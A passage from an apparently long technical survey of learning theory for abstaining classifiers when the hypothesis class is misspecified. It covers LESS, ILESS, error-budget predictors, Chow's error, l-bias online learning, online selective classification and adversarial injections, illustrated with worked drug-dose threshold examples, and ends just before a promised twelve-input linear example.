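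The repair builds on a learner for noise-free data described in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). The learner receives m labeled examples at the start and then either predicts or abstains on each new input. The paper measures its coverage, the share of inputs on which it predicts, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. A learner that always abstains makes no errors but has zero coverage, so a useful guarantee has to address both measures.

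The consistent selective strategy predicts only where every hypothesis in the version space agrees. This is enumeration applied to a fixed batch of labels, and when the class contains the true function, the selective risk is zero for the same reason. Because the distribution is fixed, the share of inputs on which the learner abstains can be bounded. For a finite class, that share is, with high probability, at most of order (|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, so doubling the number of labels m roughly halves the bound.

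Infinite classes have no such limit in general. For linear classifiers, which separate the two labels with a line or plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner with zero risk must abstain on everything. On more favorable distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, coverage approaches 100% as the number of labels grows.

### Keeping every hypothesis that is nearly the best

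When labels are noisy, even the true rule disagrees with some of them, so the learner has to compare error rates. Let R(h) be the true error of a hypothesis, the probability that it gets a new label wrong, and let R̂(h) be its empirical error, the share of the m training labels that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between them. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

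σ = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

for every hypothesis at once. The strategy in El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, a paper from 2011, uses this gap as its tolerance:

1. Find ĥ, the hypothesis with the lowest empirical error.
2. Let G be the set of all hypotheses h with R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2σ.
3. For a new input, if every hypothesis in G gives the same output, predict it. Otherwise output ⊥.

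The method became known as the low-error selective strategy, or LESS. Its proof concerns h*, here the best-in-class hypothesis, which has the lowest true error in H. If every gap is at most σ, then

R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + σ ≤ R(ĥ) + σ ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2σ.

The outer steps each use the limit on the gap, and the middle step uses only the fact that no hypothesis in the class has a lower true error than h*. So h* is in G, and wherever all hypotheses in G agree, the learner predicts h*(x).

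The theorem therefore guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner agrees with h* on every input where it predicts. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, call such a learner pointwise-competitive. Its selective risk equals the error rate of h* on the same inputs, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The argument has the same form as the accuracy proof for enumeration, with h* in place of the true function. Since h* is in the class by definition, LESS needs no realizability assumption for this guarantee, but the guarantee is relative to h*, not the true function.

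### One hundred thresholds and a thousand labels

Take the drug that helps at every dose from 50 units upwards, with doses drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 and 5% of labels flipped at random. The class is the 100 threshold rules, m is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. Then

σ = √( ln 4,000 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.064,

and the learner keeps every rule whose empirical error is within 2σ, about 0.129, of the lowest.

The true rule, h₅₀, gets 5% of labels wrong. A rule whose threshold is k units away also gives the wrong answer on k of the 100 doses. On those doses it disagrees with 95% of the labels instead of 5%, so each unit adds 0.009 to its error:

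R(h_t) = 0.05 + 0.009 · |t − 50|.

Suppose for simplicity that the empirical errors equal the true ones. The learner keeps a rule 14 units from h₅₀, which has an excess error of 0.126, and discards one 15 units away, which has 0.135. The remaining rules, h₃₆ to h₆₄, disagree on doses 36 to 63, so the learner abstains on 28 of the 100 doses. On the other 72 it gives the same answer as h₅₀ and is always right about the drug.

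These numbers vary from sample to sample. In the 95% of runs where the limit on the gaps holds, every surviving rule has a true error within 4σ of the best, so the learner abstains on at most 56 doses. A single flipped label, which could make enumeration wrong on dozens of doses, now changes each rule's empirical error by at most 0.001.

This robustness requires more labels. Enumeration could identify h₅₀ from two correct labels. With 4,000 labels, LESS still abstains on 14 doses, and it needs about 205,000 before the cut-off is narrow enough that only h₅₀ remains.

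El-Yaniv and Wiener's own formula for σ also covers infinite classes. It replaces the number of hypotheses with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way:

σ = 2 · √( 2(d · ln(2me/d) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

For thresholds, d is 1. Wiener and El-Yaniv's strategy uses δ/4 in place of δ, so the cut-off at 1,000 labels is 0.66. The worst threshold is only 0.45 worse than the best, so the learner would keep all 100 rules and abstain on every dose except dose 100. It would need about 33,000 labels to reach the cut-off of 0.129. They point out that the same argument works with other bounds, and the choice of bound makes a large practical difference.

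The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing G. For each new input, it finds the lowest-error hypothesis that gives the opposite answer to ĥ, and abstains if that hypothesis's error is within 2σ of ĥ's. At a dose of 60, ĥ outputs 1, and the best rule that outputs 0 is h₆₁. Its excess error is 0.099, so the learner abstains. At 70, the best such rule is h₇₁, with an excess of 0.189, so the learner predicts 1. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this excess the disbelief index.

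Finding the lowest-error hypothesis on noisy data is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. The experiments therefore used support vector machines, a method for fitting linear classifiers, as an approximation, and tested the result on six medical data sets with 100 training examples each. The usual method abstains on inputs close to the classifier's boundary. Abstaining according to the disbelief index instead gave lower error on five data sets and about the same on the sixth. On the Pima data set, the usual method's error never fell below 8% however often it abstained, while the error with the disbelief index fell steadily to zero. These results support the index as a way of ranking inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

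### When the best rule is wrong

If the drug instead helps only from 50 to 80 units, with the same 5% of labels flipped, the best threshold is still h₅₀, but its 20 wrong doses raise its true error to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23.

With 1,000 labels, the learner again keeps h₃₆ to h₆₄. It also keeps h₉₈, h₉₉ and h₁₀₀, which miss all the doses that help but avoid most of the toxic ones. They are wrong on 34, 33 and 32 doses respectively, at most 14 more than h₅₀. Since these rules disagree with the others on most high doses, the learner abstains on doses 36 to 99. It predicts on the other 36 doses and makes one error, at dose 100, where every rule in the class outputs 1.

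With 4,000 labels the cut-off falls to 0.064, which removes the three high thresholds and leaves h₄₃ to h₅₇. The learner now recommends every dose from 57 to 100. The table is again calculated as if empirical errors equal true errors, and it includes only errors about the drug itself, not flipped labels.

| Training labels | Rules kept | Doses with a prediction | Wrong predictions | Selective risk |
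|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | h₃₆–h₆₄ and h₉₈–h₁₀₀ | 36 | 1 | 3% |
| 4,000 | h₄₃–h₅₇ | 86 | 20 | 23% |
| 205,000 | h₅₀ | 100 | 20 | 20% |

More data makes the learner's answers worse. At 4,000 labels, its selective risk is higher than the 20% that h₅₀ would have without abstention. This is because the learner abstains on doses around 50, where h₅₀ is right, and never above 80, where h₅₀ is wrong. The theorem still holds, since every prediction matches h₅₀. The learner abstains when the labels can't yet distinguish the rules in its class, and more labels distinguish them without making any of them fit.

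*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) makes a general version of this criticism, noting that methods of this kind don't guarantee an error rate within any factor of the lowest achievable on the inputs they accept. For this drug, using h₅₀ and abstaining above 80 units would give predictions on 80 doses with no errors. LESS can't find that combination, because it abstains only where the rules it keeps disagree.

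If the drug helps from 50 to 74 units instead of 50 to 80, h₅₀ and h₁₀₀ are each wrong on 26 doses and tie for best. No number of labels can break the tie, so the learner abstains on every dose from 50 to 99 forever. A designer who sees this much abstention has reason to suspect that the class is misspecified. With the upper limit at 80, the learner makes confident errors instead.

### What controls the abstention rate

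The proof that LESS agrees with h* does not bound how often it abstains. Wiener and El-Yaniv need two properties of the problem to bound that rate.

The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows as hypotheses are allowed to differ more from h*. Among all hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a share r of inputs, there is some share of inputs on which at least two disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that share to r. For thresholds θ is 2, since rules up to 14 units either side of h₅₀ each differ from it on at most 14 doses but together disagree on 28. For some classes and distributions θ is infinite, and this bound is then uninformative.

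A Bernstein condition requires any hypothesis with nearly the lowest error to give nearly the same outputs as h*. For two labels it takes the form

Pr[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ β₁ · (R(h) − R(h*))^β₂,

for some β₁ of at least 1 and some β₂ between 0 and 1. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − β₁ · θ · (4σ)^β₂.

For the drug that helps from 50 upwards, each dose on which a classifier disagrees with h₅₀ adds 0.009 to its error, so β₂ is 1 and β₁ is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With 1,000 labels, the formula limits abstention to 1.11 × 2 × 0.258, or about 57%. For the drug that is toxic above 80, h₁₀₀ disagrees with h₅₀ on half of all doses, but its error is only 0.108 higher. That raises β₁ to about 4.6, so the formula gives a limit above 100% even with 4,000 labels. For the drug that stops helping after 74 units, h₅₀ and h₁₀₀ have the same error but still disagree on half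 of all doses, so no value of β₁ satisfies the condition.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, object to this condition because it presupposes a single best hypothesis, which they consider unlikely in noisy agnostic problems. They add that one well-known argument for the condition, based on limits to the noise near the boundary, is guaranteed to work only if the class contains the Bayes classifier, the rule that gives each input its more probable label. Requiring this is close to assuming realizability again. Unlike in enumeration, the agreement with h* holds for any class, while the limit on abstention may depend on how well the class fits.

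The improved version, ILESS, removes the condition. Its tolerance shrinks faster than that of LESS when the best hypothesis has a low error, and its abstention rate is at most θ · R₀, where R₀ is 2R(h*) plus terms that vanish as m grows. With unlimited labels, abstention is at most 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 20% for the drug that helps from 50 upwards, and 92% for the one that is toxic above 80. The actual rates may be far lower.

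Gelbhart and El-Yaniv show that without further assumptions some abstention of this size is unavoidable. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is always 0. The class has two rules, one that outputs 1 only on the lowest tenth of the inputs and one that outputs 1 only on the highest tenth. Each has an error of 10%, so they tie, and a learner that answers only where both agree abstains on 20% of inputs. Those are all the inputs on which either rule is wrong, so every answer the learner gives is right. If the class contained only one of the two rules, there would be no second rule to disagree with it, and the learner would answer everything and be wrong 10% of the time.

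Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also built an active learner, Active-ILESS, which requests a label only when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Otherwise it records their shared prediction as if it were an observed label. They acknowledge that these self-made labels can differ from the true ones, and prove that h* still remains in the version space. For the drug that is toxic above 80, once only thresholds near 50 remained, the learner would label a dose of 90 as helpful and add that label to its data.

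### Spending an error budget

A learner can answer more often if it may disagree a little with each remaining hypothesis than if it answers only when they all agree. The predictor in Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) takes a set V of hypotheses, a batch of unlabeled inputs and an error budget η. For each input, it chooses the probabilities of answering 1, answering 0 and abstaining. It maximizes coverage while keeping its expected disagreement with each hypothesis in V to at most a fraction η of the batch. This is a linear program, which standard methods can solve.

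Let V be h₃₆ to h₆₄, let the batch be the 100 doses, and let η be 0.05. Every answer of 0 between 36 and 63 contradicts h₃₆, and every answer of 1 in that range contradicts h₆₄, so the predictor can give at most five of each. It answers 0 from 36 to 40 and 1 from 59 to 63, and abstains on 18 doses instead of 28.

If the class contains the true rule and the labels are free of noise, the predictor answers at most a fraction η of the batch incorrectly. In the agnostic case, V is a set that contains h* with high probability, and the fraction of wrong answers is at most R(h*) + η. For the drug that is toxic above 80 units, this bound is 0.23 + 0.05, or 28%. The best threshold gets 23% of doses wrong when it answers every one, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that abstaining prevents any errors.

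### Abstaining because the label is nearly random

If a dose helps 51% of patients, establishing that the figure is above half takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, labels, and the answer hardly matters. Chow's error, a measure from 1970, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong prediction and ½ − γ to abstaining, slightly less than the average loss of a random guess. With γ = 0.1, the learner only has to estimate the probability to within about 0.1, which takes on the order of 100 labels.

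Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, applied this to active learning. They aim for a Chow's error at most ε above the ordinary error of the best classifier in the class. The number of labels needed can grow in proportion to 1/ε² without abstention, but abstention reduces this to a power of log(1/ε), without any assumption about how well the class fits. However, the algorithm has to maintain a version space and find lowest-error hypotheses, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general.

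*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) makes the method efficient by replacing yes-or-no rules with functions that estimate the probability of the label 1. The algorithm keeps every function whose squared error is close to the lowest. The kept functions give a range of probabilities for each input, and the algorithm abstains only if the whole range lies between ½ − γ and ½ + γ. With γ = 0.1, it abstains when the range is 0.42 to 0.57. When the range is 0.3 to 0.9, it requests a label during training, and after training it predicts whichever label its best function favors.

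In this framework ⊥ means the learner has good evidence that the label is close to a coin flip. Zhu and Nowak present this as an advantage, because the system won't send easy cases to a human expert. But it is the opposite of what the MIRI researchers wanted from ⊥, since the learner still makes a prediction when the remaining functions disagree widely about an input.

In their main theorems, Zhu and Nowak assume that the class contains the true probability function. They relax this by allowing an approximation error of κ, meaning that some function in the class is within κ of the true probability at every input. Their guarantee then requires κ ≤ ε, where ε is the accuracy the designer asks for.

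That rules out the toxic drug. With 5% of labels flipped, the probability of the label 1 is 0.95 at 80 units and 0.05 at 81. A function that never decreases with the dose must be off by at least 0.45 at one of those two doses, so the theorem applies only if ε is at least 0.45, which is close to the 0.5 error of random guessing. Zhu and Nowak leave open to what extent an efficient algorithm can handle larger approximation errors.

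*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) continues work on abstention costs for problems with many labels, treating abstention as an additional label with its own cost. Minimizing the resulting error directly is intractable for most hypothesis classes, so the method minimizes a substitute that is easier to optimize. Its guarantees relate the substitute error to the original error for the specific hypothesis class used and for finite amounts of data.

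### Limits measured against the true labels

Guarantees other than agreement with h* are possible without realizability. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) let the designer set a separate limit on each kind of error, such as missing at most 10% of the doses that help and wrongly recommending at most 10% of those that don't. The learner picks two rules from the class, one marking the inputs that could have the label 0 and the other marking those that could have the label 1, and abstains on inputs that both mark. Among the pairs that stay within the limits, it chooses the one with the smallest overlap.

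Suppose the learner uses the threshold class for the drug that helps from 50 to 80, with exact labels and unlimited data. The rule for "could help" has to include at least 90% of the 31 helpful doses, so it can start as high as 53. The rule for "could be useless or harmful" has to include at least 90% of the other 69 doses, and since some of those are very low, it has to start at 7 or below. The two rules overlap from 53 to 100. The learner abstains on those 48 doses and answers "doesn't help" from 1 to 52, which is wrong only at 50, 51 and 52. The learner uses the same inadequate class as LESS but never recommends a toxic dose.

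The approach assumes that some pair of rules in the class meets the error limits. This is much weaker than realizability, and it always holds if the class includes the rule "mark everything", because the learner can then abstain on every input. A poor class leads to more abstention instead of more errors. With n labels, the learner abstains more often than the best possible pair by a margin of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and Kalan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. The error limits hold only up to a small slack that shrinks with more data, unless the learner randomizes some of its decisions.

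The limits apply to the average over each group of inputs. In the example, the three helpful doses that the learner rejects make up the full 10% that is permitted, and a patient who needs 51 units gets the wrong answer every time.

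## Online classification when every rule has exceptions

LESS and the methods built on it don't cover the adversarial inputs that KWIK allows. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) measure misspecification for such inputs by counting exceptions. Their l-bias assumption is that some hypothesis in H labels all but at most l inputs correctly. With l = 0, this is realizability.

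Their protocol is easier on the learner than KWIK. The learner may make up to k mistakes, an idea they take from Sayedi and colleagues, and it sees the true label in every round, even after a prediction. They call a round nontrivial if the learner abstains or makes a mistake, and ask whether the number of nontrivial rounds can stay finite however long the run lasts.

### One rule and a few exceptions

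Suppose the class has a single hypothesis, that a drug is safe for every patient. There are infinitely many patients, each a new input, and the hypothesis is wrong about at most l of them. The learner must make at most k mistakes, where k is less than l. The adversary responds to each patient as follows.

1. If the learner predicts "safe", the patient has a bad reaction, which uses up one exception.
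2. If the learner predicts "unsafe", the patient is fine, as the rule predicts.
3. If the learner abstains, the patient is also fine.

Every prediction is therefore a mistake, so a learner that predicted k + 1 times would break its guarantee of at most k mistakes. The adversary would have used at most k + 1 exceptions, which is within the limit of l, so the l-bias assumption would still hold. The learner can therefore predict at most k times and must abstain on all other patients, no matter how many arrive.

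KWIK allows no mistakes, so k = 0, and a single possible exception (l = 1) is enough to defeat it, because the next patient could always be the exception. With a finite set of inputs, such as 100 doses, it may have to abstain on all 100 of them, which is no better than memorization. Li and colleagues had left open how to adapt KWIK to unrealizable targets. For yes-or-no labels, this argument rules out keeping the same promise with a class that is only slightly wrong. (The argument doesn't carry over to numerical predictions, which can be off by a small amount.)

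Adding hypotheses to the class doesn't help, because the adversary needs only one of them to play against. The argument therefore works for any class with an endless supply of inputs. Returning to KWIK's own feedback doesn't help either, because it gives the learner fewer labels.

If k equals l, the learner can predict "safe" for every patient, making at most l mistakes and never abstaining. Abstention therefore doesn't help for this class at any value of k, because a learner that may make only l − 1 mistakes has to abstain forever.

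Learning the exceptions depends on seeing labels after predictions. If an exceptional patient comes back every week, the learner in Zhang and Chaudhuri's protocol sees the first bad reaction and gets that patient right afterwards. Under KWIK's feedback, which reveals labels only when the learner abstains, it would repeat the mistake every week.

### Randomized learners and infinite classes

The adversary's strategy relies on knowing what the learner will do, so a learner might try to choose its answers at random. Zhang and Chaudhuri let the learner assign probabilities to "safe", "unsafe" and ⊥, which the adversary can see. The learner's mistake penalty is the probability it assigned to the wrong label, and its abstention penalty is the probability it assigned to ⊥.

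Take l = 2 and k = 1. The adversary makes a patient an exception whenever the learner gives "safe" a probability above k/l = ½. Two such rounds would push the learner's expected mistakes above its limit of 1, so there can be at most one, and the adversary stays within its two exceptions. In all other rounds the patient is fine and the learner gives "unsafe" and ⊥ a combined probability of at least ½. These "unsafe" probabilities also count as expected mistakes, so they total at most 1. After 1,000 such rounds, the abstention penalty is therefore at least 499, and it keeps growing as the run continues.

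Infinite classes can require a larger budget of mistakes, which depends on the Littlestone dimension, d. This is the depth of the deepest complete tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label, in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some hypothesis in the class. It is also the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on a learner that must always answer, even when the class contains the truth. For the 100 threshold rules, d is 6, because the adversary can choose doses near the middle of the remaining thresholds and leave about half of them each time. If a dose can be any real number, d is infinite, because there is always another dose between two remaining thresholds.

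Now suppose the class contains every rule of the form "the drug is safe for everyone except these patients", with at most d patients on the list. This class has Littlestone dimension d. If the true labels may differ from the best rule in the class on up to l patients, the adversary can choose up to l + d exceptions, and the learner can't avoid endless abstention unless it is allowed at least l + d mistakes. With d = 3 and l = 2, it must be allowed at least five mistakes. Even with l = 0, when the class contains the truth, it must be allowed at least three.

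Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a budget of l + d is also enough for any class of Littlestone dimension d. Their limit on nontrivial rounds is

(k + 1) · e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)),

where e is about 2.718. With d = 3 and l = 2, this is about 977,000 rounds for k = 5 and about 370 for k = 11. It can be very loose, since for the class of patient lists the true number is five in both cases.

### How extra mistakes reduce abstention

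For a finite class, a budget of k ≥ l mistakes is enough, whatever the Littlestone dimension. Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm then has at most

e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1 − l))

nontrivial rounds. The table applies this to a class of 1,000 hypotheses with up to two exceptions. For comparison, it gives the limit without exceptions, (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1)), which comes from Sayedi and colleagues.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Nontrivial rounds, no exceptions | Nontrivial rounds, up to two exceptions |
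|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 8,155 |
| 3 | 22 | 344 |
| 4 | 20 | 136 |
| 5 | 19 | 92 |

Sayedi and colleagues' method for one mistake shows why allowing a few mistakes helps so much. Suppose the learner starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one of which has no exceptions. Each input splits the remaining hypotheses by the label they predict. If the smaller side has at least 32 hypotheses (about √1,000), the learner abstains, and the true label then eliminates at least 32, so this happens at most 31 times. If the smaller side has fewer than 32, the learner predicts the larger side's label. If that is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and ordinary enumeration finishes with at most 30 more abstentions.

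Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm generalizes this. It replaces H with the larger class of functions that differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs, and keeps a version space of these functions. Once it has used up its allowed mistakes, it works like enumeration. Before that, when the functions disagree, it computes how many nontrivial rounds an adversary could still force after each of its three possible outputs. It chooses the output with the lowest number, which gives it the best worst case of any deterministic learner.

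The limit comes from a counting argument. To force t nontrivial rounds on a learner allowed k mistakes, the adversary needs a class that can label those rounds in at least as many ways as there are of choosing at most k + 1 items out of t. A finite class H with l exceptions provides at most |H| times the number of ways of choosing at most l items out of t. As t grows, the number needed grows like t^(k+1) and the number available grows like t^l, so the adversary eventually runs out of labelings when k is at least l. When k is less than l, this argument gives no limit, and the patient example shows that none exists. For 1,000 hypotheses and two exceptions, solving the inequality gives a limit of 3,000 rounds for k = 2 and 26 for k = 5. The formula in the table is simpler but looser.

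The l-bias assumption is still a realizability assumption, applied to a larger class. If the designer sets l = 2 and a third patient reacts badly, the guarantee fails in the same way as before. After two bad reactions, all remaining functions agree that everyone else is safe, so the learner's third mistake is a confident error.

Counting exceptions suits a rule with a few isolated exceptions, such as patients with a rare allergy, but not a class whose rules all have the wrong shape. For the drug that helps only from 50 to 80 units, the best threshold is wrong on 20 of the 100 doses, so l is 20. With k = 20, the formula gives a bound of about 5,700 nontrivial rounds, although memorization would need at most 100 abstentions and make no mistakes. If a dose can be any real number, the best threshold has infinitely many exceptions, and no value of l is large enough.

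Label noise has a similar effect. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that adding the round number to each input makes every input distinct, so each wrong label counts as one exception. If 5% of labels are wrong over 10,000 rounds, l is about 500, and the guarantee applies only to a learner allowed at least that many mistakes.

### Comparing the learner with a competitor

Another response is to drop the fixed limit on mistakes and bound the learner's regret, its excess cost over the best available rule. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, charge the learner 1 for a mistake and a fixed cost c, at most 1, for abstaining. The learner can draw on K experts, each of which combines a prediction rule with a rule for when to abstain. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at most

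√(2(c² + 1) · T · ln K).

With c = 0.3, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 388, or 4% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, it is at most about 3,880, or 0.4%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the labels.

However, the guarantee sets no separate limit on mistakes. If the best expert never errs and abstains on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, its total loss is 300. The learner's loss may then be as high as 688, and all of it could come from mistakes. The feedback is also the reverse of KWIK's, because the learner sees a label only when it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a voice assistant that says it doesn't understand never finds out which answer would have been right.

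Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a setting closer to KWIK. Their motivating example is a small device that handles easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a large model in the cloud, so it gets a reliable label only when it abstains. They also count mistakes and abstentions separately. Each of the N classifiers in their class may abstain on some inputs, and one abstains on everything, so the class always contains a classifier that makes no mistakes, however the labels arise. They measure the learner against the error-free classifier that abstains least.

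Their main algorithm keeps a version space and, like enumeration, gives the shared output when all the remaining classifiers agree. If they differ, the learner abstains with a small probability p, sees the label, and deletes every classifier that predicted wrongly. The rest of the time it gives one of the predictions that the remaining classifiers make. Because the learner checks at random, the adversary can't arrange for a bad classifier to err only when nobody is looking, and the learner will probably catch it after a number of mistakes on the order of 1/p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total number of mistakes is at most

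9N · ln(2N/δ) / p.

The random checks add roughly pT abstentions to the competitor's total. With ten classifiers, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner makes at most about 5,400 mistakes in a run of any length. Over a million rounds, it abstains about 100,000 more times than the competitor. This is consistent with Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bound, because the learner keeps its mistakes finite only by continuing to abstain.

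A smaller p reduces the extra abstentions and increases the mistakes. Over T rounds, the learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^μ and extra abstentions to the order of T^(1−μ), where the designer chooses μ. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off as T grows. Suppose one classifier predicts on an input and another abstains. The learner can find out whether the prediction is right only by abstaining, so it must either abstain more often or risk mistakes by predicting without knowing. Ignoring constants, a learner might make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions over a million rounds, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions.

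The usefulness of this guarantee depends on where the classifiers abstain. For the drug that is toxic above 80 units, the class might include a classifier that predicts "doesn't help" below 50, predicts "helps" from 50 to 80, and abstains above 80. This classifier makes no mistakes, so the learner will do nearly as well. But if the class contains only the thresholds, each of which is wrong on some doses, and the classifier that always abstains, then the competitor abstains on every dose. A learner that did the same would meet the guarantee.

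Gangrade and colleagues tested a related algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on readings from gas sensors. None of the 600 classifiers they used in each test was free of errors, so they deleted a classifier only when its mistakes exceeded a small tolerated share, and ignored any label that all the remaining classifiers got wrong. The learner made only a few more mistakes than the most accurate classifier and abstained about as often or less. These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't cover the modified algorithm, and the labels it ignored were the clearest evidence that its set of classifiers was inadequate.

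### Random inputs with some inserted by an adversary

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, restrict the adversary instead. Genuine inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the adversary may insert any number of other inputs among them. The learner is not told which inputs are genuine, but it sees the correct label in every round. Every mistake counts against it, while an abstention counts only if the input was genuine.

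Thresholds show how this helps. Suppose that doses can be any real number, genuine doses are spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, and the run lasts 10,000 rounds. The thresholds that fit the labels so far lie in some interval, and the learner is uncertain only about doses inside it. For these doses, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the interval, so each mistake at least halves the interval. After 14 mistakes, the interval covers less than 1/10,000 of the range of genuine doses, and the learner abstains on every dose inside it from then on. The adversary can insert thousands of doses there without causing a mistake, and on average at most one genuine dose will land there. If the learner had to answer every time, the adversary could keep choosing doses inside the interval and cause a mistake in every round.

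For richer classes, an input may leave a lot of uncertainty whichever label it has, and the learner then abstains. Goel and colleagues limit the total of mistakes and genuine abstentions to the order of d² · log T, where d is now the VC dimension. This requires the learner to know the distribution of genuine inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce the number of mistakes to at most

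d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3),

with at most two genuine abstentions on average. For d = 3 and 10,000 rounds, that is 96 mistakes, whatever the adversary inserts.

Performance is much worse if the learner doesn't know the distribution. For this case, Goel and colleagues had algorithms only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended the approach to every class of finite VC dimension, for an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the total error must be at least of order √T. The proof uses a tree of inputs in which each hypothesis marks one path, and the adversary arranges the inputs so that the learner learns nothing from its mistakes that would help it avoid later ones. Blanchard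 and colleagues then settled the trade-off for adversaries that fix their insertions in advance. The learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and genuine abstentions to the order of d · T^(1−α), and no learner can do better for every class. For a million rounds, d = 1 and α = 1/2, this could mean about 1,000 of each, whereas a learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes.

All four papers assume that every label, including those of inserted inputs, follows one function in the class. If the drug is toxic above 80 units, a learner left with thresholds near 50 will recommend a toxic dose here too. One genuine dose in five is toxic, so this can happen without an adversary. Goel and colleagues motivate their work with a doctor who abstains when the symptoms suggest a disease outside the doctor's knowledge. Their guarantee covers unusual patients whose diagnosis follows one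 of the learner's initial rules, but not a disease that none of those rules describes.

Heinzler's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' arguments and extends their model to noisy labels. The main difficulty is deciding when the learner has enough evidence to update. Heinzler gives an algorithm for thresholds and bounds its expected number of mistakes and of abstentions on inputs the adversary did not inject. She mentions misspecified models as a reason for studying random labels, but her result assumes the labels come from a true threshold with random errors added, so it still does not cover the drug that is toxic above 80 units.

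## KWIK regression when the class only approximates the truth

When a rule is slightly wrong on every input, as when a straight line approximates a gentle curve, counting exceptions doesn't help. The natural measure of misspecification is then the approximation error κ, the largest gap between the true function and the closest hypothesis in the class.

Szita and Szepesvári introduced the setting as agnostic KWIK learning, with reinforcement learning in mind. Many reinforcement learning agents contain a model learner, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. Under standard KWIK, an efficient model learner yields an efficient agent. Szita and Szepesvári found that this still holds when the model learner's class has a nonzero approximation error, but that learning can be substantially slower than under standard KWIK, even in simple problems. For linear classes, the learner may need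 the exponential number of labels that Taylor and colleagues objected to.

### Why the margin has to grow

A learner whose class comes within κ of the truth may be unable to predict to within κ. Suppose the class has only two hypotheses, "every trip costs 10" and "every trip costs 12", and κ is 1. The first hundred trips all cost 11, which is within κ of both. The next trip could cost 9 if the first hypothesis is the close one, or 13 if the second is. A prediction of 11 could therefore be off by 2, and any other prediction could be off by more. If the designer sets the accuracy ε at 1.9, the learner has to abstain, and an adversary can force it to abstain forever by setting every cost at 11. If ε is 2, the learner can answer 11 from the start and never abstain.

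For any finite class, ε = 2κ is enough when the labels are free of noise. The enumeration algorithm needs two changes:

1. Delete a hypothesis only if it misses a label by more than κ.
2. If the remaining hypotheses' values for an input lie within 2κ of each other, predict the midpoint of their range. Otherwise abstain.

The closest hypothesis is always within κ of the truth, so the learner never eliminates it. When the learner predicts, this hypothesis is within κ of the predicted midpoint, so the prediction is within 2κ of the truth. When the learner abstains, two remaining hypotheses differ by more than 2κ. No label can be within κ of both, so the learner eliminates at least one. It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in the original algorithm.

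If κ = 1 and the two remaining hypotheses predict 10 and 16, the learner abstains, and a label of 15.2 eliminates the hypothesis that predicted 10. If the two hypotheses instead predict 10 and 11.5, the learner answers 10.75.

This guarantee is useful only when κ is small. For the drug that is toxic above 80 units, κ is at least ½ for any class of functions that never decrease with the dose. The guarantee then allows an error of 2κ, which is at least 1, so any prediction satisfies it.

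A linear class has infinitely many hypotheses, so the bound of |H| − 1 abstentions is infinite. Rounding the weights makes the class finite, but allowing ten values for each of d weights gives 10^d hypotheses, so the bound is exponential in d. When ε is only a few times κ, exponential growth in the number of abstentions is unavoidable.

### Twelve inputs in four dimensions

In the path-finding example with the surcharge, the noise-free linear learner made an error of 4, although the best linear rule was never off by more than 4/3. A slightly larger example shows how many abstentions a learner would need to rule out errors of this relative size. There are twelve inputs with four features each:

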